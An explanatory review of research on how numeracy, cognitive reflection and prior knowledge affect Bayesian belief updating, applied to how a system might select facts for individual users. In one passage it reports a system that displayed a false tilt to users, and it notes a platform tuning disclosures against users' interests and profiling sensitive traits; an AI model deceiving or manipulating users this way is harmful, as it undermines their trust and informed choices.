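# Numeracy, cognitive reflection and prior knowledge in belief updating, and choosing facts for individual users

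## Why does choosing facts for someone require knowing how they update?

Belief updating means revising how likely a person thinks a claim is after they receive new information. Their probability for the claim beforehand is the prior, and their probability afterward is the posterior. Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability theory, specifies what the posterior should be, given the prior and the strength of the information. People depart from this rule to different degrees, and psychologists and economists have tried to explain the differences. Much of that work concerns numeracy (the ability to understand and use numbers, especially proportions and probabilities), cognitive reflection (the tendency to check and override a first answer that is wrong) and what the person already knows about the subject.

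These differences matter to any system that has more true facts to tell a user than the user has time to hear. A health app might hold forty accurate statements about a drug but have room on the screen for two. A shopping assistant might have complete information about a used car but time for only one sentence before the buyer decides. A system meant to help the user should pick the facts that do the most good. Fact selection is choosing which of several true and relevant facts to tell a person when there isn't room for all of them.

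*Assisted Perception* (Reddy, Levine and Dragan, 2020) describes a phone app that guides a visually impaired person through a building by naming nearby objects. A full list would overwhelm the listener, so the app names one object, ideally a landmark visible only from where the person stands. The best choice depends on which objects the person remembers, so Reddy and colleagues had their system learn from a user's past actions how that user turns observations into beliefs. In a lunar-landing video game, the system went beyond selecting facts and displayed a false tilt, which may have offset users' tendency to underestimate the tilt. A user model is a system's representation of what a person believes and how that person updates those beliefs.

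### What a fact is worth

Decision analysts measure the benefit of a piece of information by its value of information. In 1959, Schlaifer defined this, for someone indifferent to risk, as the expected monetary benefit of learning an uncertain outcome before choosing. Raiffa and Howard were among those who extended the idea to people who do care about risk, according to *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems*. Here, the value of information is the expected payoff of what a person does after hearing a fact minus the expected payoff of what they would have done without it, both calculated using the true probabilities.

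A fact can improve a person's decision only by changing it, and it can change the decision only through the person's posterior belief. *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules* (Whitmeyer, 2023) gives a small numerical example of how much this matters, retold here with a shopkeeper deciding whether to place a seasonal order. The order earns 20 if demand is strong and loses 30 if demand is weak, so it is worth placing only if the chance of strong demand is above 60 percent. The shopkeeper initially puts that chance at 50 percent and would not order.

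Suppose a shopkeeper then sees a trade forecast that is always favorable when demand is going to be strong, but is also favorable seven times out of nine when demand is going to be weak. A favorable forecast is therefore only slight evidence of strong demand, and the correct posterior is 9/16, about 56 percent. A shopkeeper who reasons correctly still does not order, so the forecast is worth nothing to them. A shopkeeper who overreacts and arrives at 62.5 percent places the order and loses about 1.9 on average each time. Unfavorable forecasts don't change the decision, so across all forecasts the information is worth about −1.7 to the shopkeeper who overreacts, even though nobody lied.

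Updating too little does less damage than updating too much. Suppose the evidence warrants 70 percent and a stubborn shopkeeper moves only to 58. The shopkeeper misses an expected gain of 5 but ends no worse off than with no forecast. Whitmeyer credits earlier economists with the general result that someone whose posterior always falls between the prior and the correct posterior never loses, on average, from getting some information rather than none. Such a person can still do worse with a more informative source than with a less informative one. Whitmeyer considers rules that turn the correct posterior into the person's own by a fixed formula, and proves that only Bayes' rule among them ensures that more information never hurts and always helps in at least one decision.

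The definition uses the true probabilities because people approve of their choices when they make them. If we judged those choices by people's own estimates, no fact could ever hurt anyone. For example, the excitable shopkeeper's estimate of 62.5 percent gives the order an expected gain of 1.25, so it looks like a good bet.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) expresses the benefit of a piece of information as the most that a perfect reasoner could gain from it on top of what the person already knows, minus a "behavioral penalty" for the person's imperfect use of it. When the penalty is larger than the gain, the information does harm. In one of the paper's cases, a doctor gets a recommendation from an AI system, fails to notice that it already rests on test results the doctor has seen, and so counts those results twice.

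In *Should I stay or should I show?*, Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026) do not assume that people reason perfectly. They define the value of information for a case as the expected loss from people's decisions without the information minus the expected loss with it. With a limited budget, the best policy reveals the information in the cases where this difference is positive and largest. They also define the effect for a single decision-maker, but average it over a population because their policy has to serve whoever makes the next decision.

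### Bayes' rule, with and without weights

Bayes' rule is simplest in terms of odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 10 percent is odds of 1 to 9. A signal is a piece of information that is more likely if the claim is true than if it is false, or the reverse, and its likelihood ratio is how many times more likely it is if the claim is true. Then:

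posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The buyer of the used car thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the gearbox is failing, and the assistant then mentions a warning code in the car's log. If the code appears in 90 percent of cars with failing gearboxes and 10 percent of cars with sound ones, its likelihood ratio is 9. Multiplying the buyer's prior odds of 1 to 9 by 9 gives even odds, so the buyer should now believe there is a 50 percent chance that the gearbox is failing. This is the Bayesian benchmark, the posterior that Bayes' rule gives for the buyer's own prior and the stated strength of the signal. Because the benchmark depends on the buyer's prior, two buyers with different priors can both match their benchmarks and still disagree about the car.

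Psychologists had claimed that people revising their beliefs ignore the prior or the background frequency. Grether (1980), in *Bayes Rule as a Descriptive Model*, restated that claim within a more general model, and economists still use the weighted rule that carries his name:

posterior odds = (prior odds)^a × (likelihood ratio)^b

In logarithms this is a sum, a × log(prior odds) + b × log(likelihood ratio), so a is simply the weight on the prior and b the weight on the signal. Under Bayes' rule both equal 1. The same warning code then takes differently weighted buyers to very different places:

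| a | b | Posterior | What the buyer does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | Follows Bayes' rule |
| 0.5 | 1 | 75% | Half forgets that failing gearboxes are rare |
| 2 | 1 | 10% | Leans so hard on their rarity that the code changes nothing |
| 1 | 0.5 | 25% | Discounts the code |
| 1 | 2 | 90% | Takes the code for much stronger evidence than it is |

Kobayashi (2026), in *Dynamic Non-Bayesian Persuasion*, calls a weight a below 1 base-rate neglect and one above 1 base-rate overweighting. Overreaction and underreaction here mean moving further, or less far, than the Bayesian benchmark after a signal, whichever weight is responsible. The excitable shopkeeper overreacted with a b of about 2. (The shopkeeper's prior was even, and at even odds a makes no difference.)

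One answer is not enough to tell the weights apart. A buyer with a = 0.5 and b = 1 goes to 75 percent after the warning code, and so does a buyer with a = 1 and b = 1.5. If both had instead seen a clean inspection report with a likelihood ratio of 1/9, the benchmark would be 1.2 percent. The buyer with a = 0.5, who neglects the base rate, would move too little and stop at 3.6 percent, while the other would move too far, to 0.4 percent. So base-rate neglect looks like overreaction to bad news about the car but underreaction to good news.

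Kobayashi points out that when a is below 1, belief drifts toward 50:50 even without news, because each round of updating discounts the prior again. With a = 0.5, an uninformative message moves the car buyer from 10 percent to 25. If the warning code comes next, the buyer ends at 84 percent instead of 75. A system with room for two facts would then have to take into account whether it delivers them together or in sequence. The timing makes no difference for anyone with a = 1, whatever their b.

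### Numeracy, reflection and prior knowledge

Numeracy ranges from counting and measurement to fractions, percentages and probabilities. In *Measuring Risk Literacy*, Cokely, Galesic and colleagues (2012) focus on the upper end, which they call statistical numeracy. They mean an understanding of the operations of probabilistic and statistical computation, such as comparing and converting probabilities and proportions. Their Berlin Numeracy Test has four questions and takes about three minutes. A computerized version uses only two or three of the questions, with a harder one after a correct answer and an easier one after a wrong answer.

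In one question on the numeracy test, test-takers work out the probability that a poisonous mushroom is red. In the forest described, 20 percent of the mushrooms are red. A red mushroom has a 20 percent chance of being poisonous, and any other mushroom has a 5 percent chance. Out of 100 mushrooms, 4 of the 20 red ones and 4 of the 80 others are poisonous, so the answer is 50 percent. This is an application of Bayes' rule, with prior odds of 1 to 4 and a likelihood ratio of 4. The test therefore includes an updating problem, which matters when interpreting a finding that high scorers update well.

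Cognitive reflection is the ability or inclination to stop and think before giving the first answer that comes to mind. *Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making* (Frederick, 2005) introduced the Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT), three short problems meant to measure it. The best-known problem asks how much a ball costs if a bat and the ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. The correct answer is 5 cents. The intuitive answer is 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20.

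Sinayev and Peters (2015), in *Cognitive reflection vs. calculation in decision making*, divide solving the bat-and-ball problem into two steps. A person has to notice that the tempting answer, 10 cents, is wrong, and then set up and solve the equation for the right price. Someone can notice the error but get the algebra wrong, and so give a different wrong answer. Sinayev and Peters therefore score separately how often a person avoids the tempting answer and how often the person is right after avoiding it. The usual Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT) score, which counts correct answers, mixes reflection with arithmetic skill.

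Prior knowledge is what a person knows about the subject before hearing the new fact. Unlike numeracy, it varies by topic, so the same person may know a lot about gearboxes and nothing about blood pressure. It helps set the prior and determines how much of a fact is new. Amin and colleagues measure this newness as the value of the person's information and the new information together, minus the value of the person's information alone, so a fact the person already knows scores zero. Prior knowledge can also make a fact more valuable. In their example, a doctor will treat a rare disease only above a certain probability. Neither the doctor's bedside observations nor the AI system's reading of the records is enough to reach that threshold alone, but the two together may be.

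### The tension

A system that selects facts by their value has to predict what the user will believe after seeing each one. The simplest approach is to assume that every user is Bayesian. This requires only a guess at each user's prior, but it predicts many people wrongly. Averaging can also hide the errors. If one buyer with b = 0.5 and another with b = 2 both see the warning code, they end at 25 and 90 percent. Their average is 57.5 percent, not far from the Bayesian benchmark of 50, even though the system has badly misjudged both buyers.

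In *Less Rational, More Transparent*, Feng, Ho and colleagues (2026) show how much a platform can lose by making a similar assumption in a related problem. Their platform decides how much to reveal to users and wants them to take a particular action, such as accepting a trip or buying a product, so its interests differ from theirs. If users are perfectly rational, its best policy is to put the same badge on every option above a quality threshold, with the threshold set so low that users who see the badge are only just willing to accept. A user whose choices are slightly noisy accepts such an option only about half the time, so the platform can end up with as little as half of what it could have earned by knowing how noisy the user is. This noise reflects how sharply people respond to differences in expected payoff, which is separate from a and b. But Feng and colleagues also remark that the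 noise level is an individual trait and that estimating it requires that user's own choices, and the same applies to both weights.

*More Than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2025) gives an idea of what the realistic alternative involves. In its user model, a person acts sensibly on faulty memories. The model uses the person's moves through a maze to infer how quickly those memories decay and what the person now wrongly believes, so that an assistant can choose between a gentle reminder and outright advice. The users so far are simulated. With a real user, the assistant would watch each step the person takes and draw conclusions about the limits of that person's mind.

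A system could also ask its users to take a numeracy test, or try to guess their scores from their behavior. However it gets the information, it then holds a profile, the part of a user model that is specific to one identified person, such as an estimate of numeracy or a value for b. Without profiles, it can follow a uniform policy, a rule of giving every user the same facts in the same situation, but some of those facts will lead some users to make worse decisions. To predict more accurately how people will respond to a fact, a system has to learn more about them, including things they may never have chosen to reveal.

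## Do people with higher scores update closer to Bayes' rule?

To measure how far someone's belief is from the Bayesian answer, researchers need to know the person's prior and the exact strength of the signal. They rarely know either outside the laboratory, so since the 1960s psychologists have used a game that fixes both. An experimenter shows a participant two bags of poker chips, one with 70 red chips and 30 blue, the other with 30 red and 70 blue. The experimenter tosses a coin to choose a bag, hides the result and draws one chip. If the chip is red, the participant estimates the probability that it came from the mostly red bag. The coin toss makes the prior 50 percent and the mix of chips gives a likelihood ratio of 70/30, so the Bayesian answer is 70 percent.

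Researchers call this the bookbag-and-poker-chip design, and they often replace the chips with beads, balls or playing cards. When the prior is even and the two bags mirror each other, the correct answer after one draw is the share of the majority color, so a chip from these bags is a 70 percent signal. Few participants care which bag was chosen, so loyalty and self-interest can do little to distort their answers.

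### Too much from weak signals, too little from strong ones

For decades, these experiments had a standard finding that people update their beliefs too little, but they mostly used strong signals. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2024) cites a 2019 survey of 21 papers with about 500 experimental conditions. Whenever participants in those papers saw a single signal of this mirrored kind, it was at least a 60 percent signal.

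Augenblick and colleagues ran the game with 500 online participants and 16 signal strengths, from barely above 50 percent to about 95 percent. A computer picked a green or a purple deck with equal probability and showed the suit of one card from it. Participants then gave the percentage chance that the card came from each deck. The decks had 337 or 1,665 cards, so a suit's share might be 202 out of 337 instead of a round number. Each person played 12 rounds. Five randomly chosen participants won a bonus of $10 or $100, and accurate answers raised the chance of getting $100.

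Almost everyone moved in the right direction. On average, however, participants overreacted to weak signals and underreacted to strong ones, and the switch came at 64 percent, a likelihood ratio of about 1.8. A short formula fits the averages well. In natural logarithms,

perceived log-odds = 0.88 × (true log-odds)^0.76

The exponent of 0.76 measures how sensitive people are to differences in signal strength and is distinct from the weight b, which the formula implies separately for each signal. A 55 percent signal has true log-odds of 0.20. Raising this to the power 0.76 gives 0.295, and multiplying by 0.88 gives 0.26, which corresponds to 56.5 percent. For a 90 percent signal, the same steps reduce the log-odds from 2.20 to 1.60, or about 83 percent.

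| Signal, and correct answer from a 50% prior | Answer from the formula | Implied weight on the signal (b) |
|---|---|---|
| 50.5% | 51.1% | 2.25 |
| 55% | 56.5% | 1.29 |
| 64% | 64% | 1.00 |
| 75% | 72% | 0.86 |
| 90% | 83% | 0.73 |

The average overreaction never exceeds about 1.5 percentage points, while the average underreaction reaches about 7. Overreaction to a weak signal will therefore change few decisions unless the person is already close to a threshold, as the shopkeeper with the trade forecast was.

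Augenblick and colleagues attribute the pattern to people's uncertainty about how strong a signal is. Someone who sees a spade knows that it favors the deck with more spades, but not by how much. A person with no idea of a signal's strength would treat every signal as average, overreacting to weak signals and underreacting to strong ones. A person with a rough estimate moves partway from the average toward that estimate. In their model, the exponent is the variance of signal strengths divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the person's estimation errors. Someone who estimates perfectly has an exponent of 1 and follows Bayes' rule, and the exponent falls toward 0 as the errors grow.

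The pattern also appears outside card games with even odds. In a follow-up experiment, Augenblick and colleagues varied the prior between one quarter and one half and found modest base-rate neglect, but the same overreaction and underreaction to signals. They also asked 500 basketball fans to estimate a team's chance of winning as a game went on. The fans overreacted to baskets in the first quarter, which are weak evidence of who will win, and underreacted to baskets in the fourth.

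People's tendency to overreact to weak signals and underreact to strong ones may not hold for more complicated facts. *Biases in Belief Updating Within and Across Domains* models a signal's strength as depending on several features, to which people pay limited attention. In this model, neglecting one feature produces that tendency, but neglecting several can produce a different pattern.

Most importantly for a system that selects facts, a person has no single b. A 90 percent signal has a likelihood ratio of 9, the same as the warning code in the used car's log. With the average weight of 0.73 and full weight on the prior, a buyer who starts at 10 percent would end at about 36 percent instead of 50. If the assistant mentioned only a faint hint of trouble, the same buyer would overreact slightly, so a profile that recorded this buyer as someone who underreacts would be wrong about the hint.

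Nor can the system simply leave the choice of facts to its users. In a 2023 working version of the paper, Augenblick and colleagues describe a round in which participants could buy up to three cards before answering. Most bought at least one card when it was a 55 percent signal, although it cost more than it was worth to them. When the cards were 73 percent signals and three was the best number to buy, 81 percent of participants bought fewer. (Some may have bought the weak cards out of curiosity.)

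### What a reflection score adds

Participants also took a reworded version of the three-question CRT. The working version of the paper reports that people who got all three questions right put 0.52 less weight on weak signals (those below 60 percent) and 0.15 more weight on strong signals (those above 70 percent) than people who got none right (standard errors 0.18 and 0.043). Chance is an unlikely explanation for either difference, though the first could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.9. Augenblick and colleagues planned this comparison before collecting the data.

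People with higher scores updated closer to Bayes' rule, moving more than others in response to strong facts and less in response to weak ones. A system that assumed reflective users always respond more to evidence would therefore be wrong about weak facts. Whether a person is likely to update too much or too little depends on the fact as well as on the person.

These differences are modest when converted to percentages. Around the average answer, a change of 0.15 in b moves the response to a 90 percent signal by four or five percentage points, and a change of 0.52 moves the response to a 55 percent signal by less than three. Even people with a perfect score of three did not follow Bayes' rule, under which the weight on the signal would stay the same as log-odds increase. In a simple linear model, their weight fell by about 0.18 for each unit of log-odds, compared with 0.48 among people who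 scored zero.

The result for weak signals warrants some caution, because part of the difference between high and low scorers could come from how carefully they entered their answers. With a 50.5 percent signal, a participant who rounds the answer up to 51 doubles the weight, and one who types 55 multiplies it by ten. Rounding is a much poorer explanation for the result on strong signals, where an error of a point or two barely changes the weight.

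For weak signals, practice mattered at least as much as the test score. Participants lowered their weight on weak signals by 0.074 with each further round, or about 0.8 between the first round and the twelfth. That is more than the difference between a CRT score of zero and a score of three. For strong signals, the gain from practice was smaller, about 0.09 over the whole game. Augenblick and colleagues looked for these practice effects only after seeing the data, but the comparison has the advantage of following the same people from round to round. People's errors with unfamiliar numbers can evidently change with practice.

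Cognitive uncertainty, economists' term for people's awareness that their answer may not be the best one, is also related to how they update. Augenblick and colleagues summarize Enke and Graeber's 2023 model as one in which people perceive new information noisily and so keep their posterior close to their prior, which makes them underreact on average. Augenblick and colleagues adapted Enke and Graeber's question about uncertainty for their own follow-up experiment. Participants who were less sure of their answers distinguished less between strong and weak signals, so they underreacted more to strong ones and overreacted more to weak ones. Enke and Graeber had not included signals weak enough to reveal the overreaction.

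In one model, people know which direction a fact should shift their belief but not how far, so they default to a moderate reaction, while in the other they don't know the direction either and default to no reaction. A user whose app reports a laboratory value might have either kind of doubt, and predicting whether they will overreact or underreact requires knowing which.

### Weight on the evidence or weight on the prior?

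The main experiment by Augenblick and colleagues started from even odds, so it can't show whether reflective people also make better use of a prior. Dickinson and Reid (2023), in *Gambling Habits and Probability Judgements in a Bayesian Task Environment*, gave 465 online participants both a prior and new evidence. One box held two black balls and one white, and the other held one black and two white. Participants saw the chances out of ten that the computer had chosen the left box, then the results of eight draws with replacement from the chosen box. They answered 20 such problems for money. In every problem, the prior favored one box and the draws favored the other.

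Dickinson and Reid found that people who scored higher on a six-question reflection test updated closer to Bayes' rule. Participants missed the Bayesian benchmark by about 28 percentage points on average, and each extra correct answer on the test went with an error about 1.5 points smaller. By that estimate, people with a perfect score still missed by about 24 points, compared with 33 for people who got nothing right. Dickinson and Reid designed the study to compare gamblers with non-gamblers, and most of the differences they predicted did not appear, though people who gambled more often were less accurate.

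People with higher reflection scores came closer to Bayes' rule almost entirely by giving the draws more weight. Across all participants, Dickinson and Reid estimated a, the weight on the prior odds, at about 0.32 and b, the weight on the draws, at about 0.29. Both are far below 1, the value under Bayes' rule. Each extra point on the reflection test added 0.036 to b and almost nothing to a. In a problem where the left box has a 1 in 10 chance beforehand and seven of the eight draws are black, the likelihood ratio is 64 and the correct answer is 88 percent. For people who don't gamble, the estimated weights imply an answer of about 58 percent with a score of zero and about 75 percent with a score of six.

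This experiment doesn't show that reflective people always give evidence more weight, because it had no weak signals on which high scorers could have moved less. Even the weakest sample, five balls of one color and three of the other, has a likelihood ratio of 4, which makes it an 80 percent signal. Every problem therefore fell in the range where Augenblick and colleagues also found that high scorers move more. Dickinson and Reid also looked at the weights by reflection score only after their planned tests had found no effect, so this part of their evidence needs repeating.

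If reflection is only weakly related to how much weight people give the prior, something else must explain why that weight differs so much between people. Ashinoff, Buck and colleagues (2022), in *The effects of base rate neglect on sequential belief updating*, measured that weight in two online experiments with 151 and 116 people. Participants saw eight beads drawn one at a time from a hidden box. They gave a probability before the first bead and after each one, so the prior for each bead was their own previous answer. The boxes held beads in ratios of 51 to 49, 60 to 40 or 90 to 10.

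Participants showed base-rate neglect. They ended up more confident in the right box when the beads of the majority color came late, because each update partly discounted what they had seen before. The order would not change a Bayesian's final belief. The typical a was a little below 1, but it varied considerably between people, and some were above 1. Even a small shortfall builds up over several beads. With an a of 0.88, the value Ashinoff and colleagues use to illustrate their model, the first bead has only about 41 percent of its original influence by the time the eighth has appeared.

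The true range may be wider than this because Ashinoff and colleagues dropped participants whose answers fitted simple shortcuts better than any updating rule. In the first experiment, these included five people who seemed to look only at the latest bead, which amounts to an a of 0. This is a reasonable way to exclude people who ignored the instructions, but a system for the public also has to work for such people.

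Ashinoff and colleagues found no specific link between a, the weight a person gives the prior, and a measure of general cognition, but with 151 people they could easily have missed a weak one. Participants whose answers varied more when the same beads appeared again in the same order tended to give the prior less weight (a rank correlation of −0.46 across both experiments). Ashinoff and colleagues suggest that these people have only an imprecise sense of what they believed a moment earlier. If so, giving that belief less weight is a sensible response to an unreliable memory rather than a failure to reason.

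Inconsistency also predicted errors in the card experiment by Augenblick and colleagues. People at the 25th percentile of inconsistency put 0.93 less weight on weak signals and 0.17 more on strong ones than people at the 75th percentile. These differences were larger than those between people with the lowest and highest CRT scores. The comparisons somewhat overstate how well inconsistency predicts errors, because the researchers calculated both from the same answers. Still, they suggest that a system would learn more about a person's updating from a few repeated questions than from a reflection test.

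An estimate of the parameter a may also reveal information about a person's delusion-like beliefs, which is far more sensitive than information about their skill with probabilities. In their second experiment, Ashinoff and colleagues recruited people with high and low scores on a questionnaire about such beliefs. The high scorers gave the prior less weight, though the correlation across all 116 participants was only −0.25.

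### Other kinds of reasoning score

Peng, Bundil and colleagues (2025), in *Neural correlates of reduced sensitivity to information about uncertainty during valuation*, tested 46 adults aged 66 to 83 with Raven's Progressive Matrices, in which people complete abstract visual patterns. This measures a different kind of reasoning from cognitive reflection. Participants also named the lowest price at which they would sell a chance to win 10 euros on a draw from an urn. They then saw a ball drawn from the urn and could change their price. Sometimes the ball gave them information about how many winning balls the urn contained, and at other times they already knew the chance of winning, so the ball was irrelevant.

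Participants changed their selling prices too little after informative draws, and they also changed them after irrelevant draws, when a Bayesian would not have. People with higher Raven's scores came closer to the Bayesian model. The correlation between score and error was −0.38 after Peng and colleagues adjusted for errors in people's initial prices for the gambles. Because the group was small, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.1 to −0.6. A selling price also depends on how much a person likes to gamble, not just on what they believe, so these errors are not purely errors of updating.

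Reacting to irrelevant information is a different error from giving a real signal the wrong weight. An irrelevant fact has a likelihood ratio of 1, so no value of b can make it move a belief. A system that predicted its users' reactions from a and b alone would miss this error, but it could avoid causing it by leaving out irrelevant facts.

### Does reflection cause better updating?

People who do better on tests of reflection or reasoning tend to update closer to Bayes' rule, but the tendency is weak. In Dickinson and Reid's data, a difference of one standard deviation in reflection score goes with a difference of about a fifth of a standard deviation in accuracy. If two participants were picked at random, the one with the higher reflection score would be more accurate only about 56 percent of the time. So although the data can establish a difference between groups, a reflection score is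 far too weak a predictor to judge an individual by.

None of these experiments shows that reflection causes better updating, because the researchers did not randomly assign people to reflect more or less. A participant who hurries through an online study for a small payment will probably do badly on both the reflection test and the probability problems. Dickinson and Reid took average response time into account and the link between reflection and updating remained, so haste does not fully explain it. But response time is a poor measure of effort, because a person can spend a long time on a page without thinking about it.

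Arithmetic skill may also explain both results, since the usual CRT score partly measures it. The card game requires it too, because a participant who sees a diamond drawn from one of two decks of 337 cards has to work out a proportion and turn it into a probability. People who are good with numbers would do well on both tasks even if they were no more inclined than anyone else to question their first thought. If so, urging users to stop and think would help little, while doing the arithmetic for them might help a great deal.

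## Is it skill with numbers or reflection that helps, and does a clearer format close the gap?

Giving people counts instead of percentages does part of the arithmetic for them. Chapman and Liu (2009), in *Numeracy, frequency, and Bayesian reasoning*, tried both formats on a problem about a prenatal blood test that screens for Down's syndrome. In the percentage version, 1 percent of babies have the syndrome, and the test is positive for 90 percent of affected babies and 1 percent of unaffected ones. The reader has to say how likely it is that a woman who tests positive has an affected baby.

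Most readers would need five steps to work out the answer. Affected babies who test positive are 1% × 90% = 0.9% of all babies. Unaffected babies are 100% − 1% = 99% of all babies, and those who test positive are 99% × 1% = 0.99%. Positive tests therefore total 0.9% + 0.99% = 1.89%, and 0.9 ÷ 1.89 gives about a 48% chance that a baby who tests positive is affected.

The other version used natural frequencies, which are counts from one imagined group. Out of 10,000 babies, 100 have Down's syndrome, and 90 of them test positive. So do 99 of the other 9,900. The reader only has to add 90 and 99 to find that 90 out of 189 positive results are correct, and doesn't need to divide because the question asks for an answer in the form "how many out of how many".

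These counts already include the prior. There are 99 false alarms because unaffected babies outnumber affected ones by 99 to 1, so a reader who never thinks about how rare the syndrome is can still get the right answer. The format should therefore protect people from base-rate neglect. But the prior is the group's, so a woman whose risk is higher would need different counts.

Counts help much less when they come from separate groups. If the problem said that 900 of every 1,000 affected babies and 10 of every 1,000 unaffected babies test positive, the reader would have to rescale both numbers before adding them. *The effects of mental steps and compatibility on Bayesian reasoning* (Ayal and Beyth-Marom, 2014) describes a 1999 experiment by Lewis and Keren in which about 30 percent of participants answered correctly with counts from one group, and 4 percent with counts from separate groups.

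Fenwick, Campitelli and Thompson (2026), in *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise*, cite a meta-analysis in which about 4 percent of people solved Bayesian problems when they were presented in percentages and 24 percent when they were presented in natural frequencies. Researchers usually accept only the exact answer, so 55 percent and 90 percent are equally wrong answers to the Down's syndrome problem. This is a stricter standard than in the card and bead experiments, which measured how far answers were from the Bayesian benchmark.

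Many wrong answers come from simple shortcuts. The most common wrong answers from Chapman and Liu's students were 90 percent and 1 percent, both of which appear in the problem. Fenwick and colleagues report that Woike and colleagues analyzed more than 10,000 responses and found that Bayes' rule and five shortcuts together accounted for about 64 percent of the answers to percentage problems.

Shortcuts are hard to represent in a user model built on the weights a and b. In the Down's syndrome problem, a person who copies the 90 percent looks like someone with b = 1 and a = 0.5. A well-known mammography problem has the same 1 percent prior, but the test detects 80 percent of cancers and gives a false alarm for 9.6 percent of healthy women. If the same person copies the 80 percent there, they look like someone with b = 1 and a = 0.16, although they ignored the prior in both problems.

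### Numeracy or reflection?

The 90 percent in the screening problem is tempting in much the same way as the 10 cents in the bat-and-ball problem, so reflective people seem more likely to resist it. In *Ecological rationality or nested sets?*, Sirota, Juanchich and Hagmayer (2013) found in one experiment that people with higher cognitive reflection were more likely to give the Bayesian answer. In a second, general cognitive ability and a preference for analytical thinking also predicted success. They concluded that people solve these problems by analyzing them, and that natural frequencies don't simply trigger the right answer.

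*Comprehension and computation in Bayesian problem solving* (Johnson and Tubau, 2015) reviewed the studies that had measured such traits. When problems used natural frequencies, higher CRT scores predicted success in studies by Sirota and colleagues, Lesage and colleagues (2013), and Sirota and Juanchich (2011). The 2011 study also found that numeracy predicted success. When problems used percentages, neither Sirota and colleagues nor Lesage and colleagues found a link with the CRT. Johnson and Tubau suggest that reflection is of little use to people who lack the skills to work out the right answer.

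These results don't show whether reflection helps separately from skill with numbers, because the usual CRT score mixes the two. Sinayev and Peters used their separate scores for reflection (avoiding the tempting answer) and calculation (getting the right answer after that) to test which predicts better decisions. In their first study, 1,413 American adults answered five problems like the bat-and-ball one. About 57 percent of the answers were the tempting error, 28 percent were correct and 15 percent were other errors.

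In their second study, Sinayev and Peters combined several kinds of decision error, such as overconfidence and giving inconsistent probabilities (for example, a 40 percent chance of having a car accident and an 80 percent chance of having none). After they accounted for intelligence and background, people who scored higher on reflection made slightly fewer errors, a borderline significant result. When they also accounted for calculation ability, reflection no longer predicted errors. Adding a separate numeracy test improved the prediction further, though all the measures together explained only 7 percent of the differences in errors between people.

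This is good evidence that much of the CRT's predictive power comes from arithmetic, but the finding may not apply fully to medical tests. None of the tasks was a medical-test problem, and few had a single wrong number as tempting as the 90 percent. The statistical adjustment may also remove some of the effect of reflection itself. To notice that 10 cents is wrong, a person has to add the two prices, so people who are poor with numbers will catch the error less often even if they are just as inclined to check.

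A purer measure of reflection would avoid numbers. Sirota and other colleagues later developed a verbal CRT made up of riddles. In one, Mary's father has five daughters, four of them called Nana, Nene, Nini and Nono. The tempting answer for the fifth daughter's name is Nunu, but the correct answer is Mary. In *The Factor Structure of Cognitive Reflection, Numeracy, and Fluid intelligence*, Sobkow, Olszewska and Sirota gave 583 Polish adults this test, the standard CRT, the Berlin Numeracy Test and a set of visual puzzles. The simplest statistical model that fitted well grouped the standard CRT problems with the numeracy questions and kept the riddles separate. Numeracy could therefore largely explain the earlier links between CRT scores and performance on medical-test problems.

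West and Brase (2023), in *Improving patient understanding of prenatal screening tests*, used riddles of this kind alongside medical-test problems. They asked 399 students to interpret a prenatal test for one of three rare genetic conditions. In one version, 4 of 2,000 embryos have the condition, 3 of those 4 test positive and so do 118 of the others, so only 3 of 121 positive results are correct. About half the students got natural frequencies and the rest got percentages, and both groups saw a tree diagram of the numbers. West and Brase also measured numeracy, the ability to read graphs, and visuospatial ability, which they tested by asking where the holes punched in a folded sheet of paper would be after it was unfolded.

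Almost nobody succeeded with percentages, and no trait predicted who would. With natural frequencies, numeracy and visuospatial ability each predicted success, while reflection and graph reading added nothing. People who scored higher on any of the four tests did somewhat better overall, but the link with reflection disappeared when West and Brase considered the traits together. The diagram may not be why visuospatial ability predicted success, since Cui, Lo and Liu (2023), in *The Use of Visualizations to Improve Bayesian Reasoning*, report that Brase and Hill (2017) found it did so with or without pictures.

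There is therefore stronger evidence that skill with numbers helps than that reflection does. West and Brase's result doesn't rule out a small separate effect of reflection, because only about 200 students saw the natural frequencies. A person who is good at spotting tricks in riddles may still accept the 90 percent without question.

A newer study that appears to favor reflection can't separate the two traits either, because it didn't measure numeracy. In *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning*, Hefter, Hinkel and Hinkel (2026) gave 86 students and physicians eight medical-test problems in percentages. People with higher CRT scores did better, with a correlation of 0.21, but in a group this size the true correlation could be anywhere from about zero to 0.4. The researchers also took off more points for confident wrong answers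 than for hesitant ones, so reflective people could have scored higher just by being less sure of their mistakes.

Researchers could make progress by sorting the wrong answers to medical-test problems as Sinayev and Peters sorted answers to the CRT. If reflection matters in its own right, people who do well on the CRT should copy the 90 percent less often than equally numerate people who do badly on it, even when they still get the problem wrong. Numeracy should matter most among people who have rejected the 90 percent.

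### Does a clearer format close the gap?

On standard medical-test problems, natural frequencies usually widen the gap between people with higher and lower numeracy. Chapman and Liu gave 346 students the Down's syndrome problem and a similar one about drunk driving, one in each format, and split the students in half by their scores on an 11-question numeracy test. On the Down's syndrome problem, natural frequencies raised the share of correct answers from 1 to 27 percent in the higher half and from 0 to 7 percent in the lower half. On the driving problem, the share rose from 7 to 31 percent in the higher half and from 1 to 10 percent in the lower half.

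Both halves did better with natural frequencies, but the higher half gained about three times as many percentage points. Many students given natural frequencies found the 90 correct positives but answered 90 out of 10,000, dividing by everyone in the group instead of everyone who tested positive. Even with this format, readers have to choose the right group themselves. Chapman and Liu also cite an earlier study of pregnancy screening by Bramwell and colleagues, in which natural frequencies helped obstetricians but not midwives, pregnant women or the women's companions.

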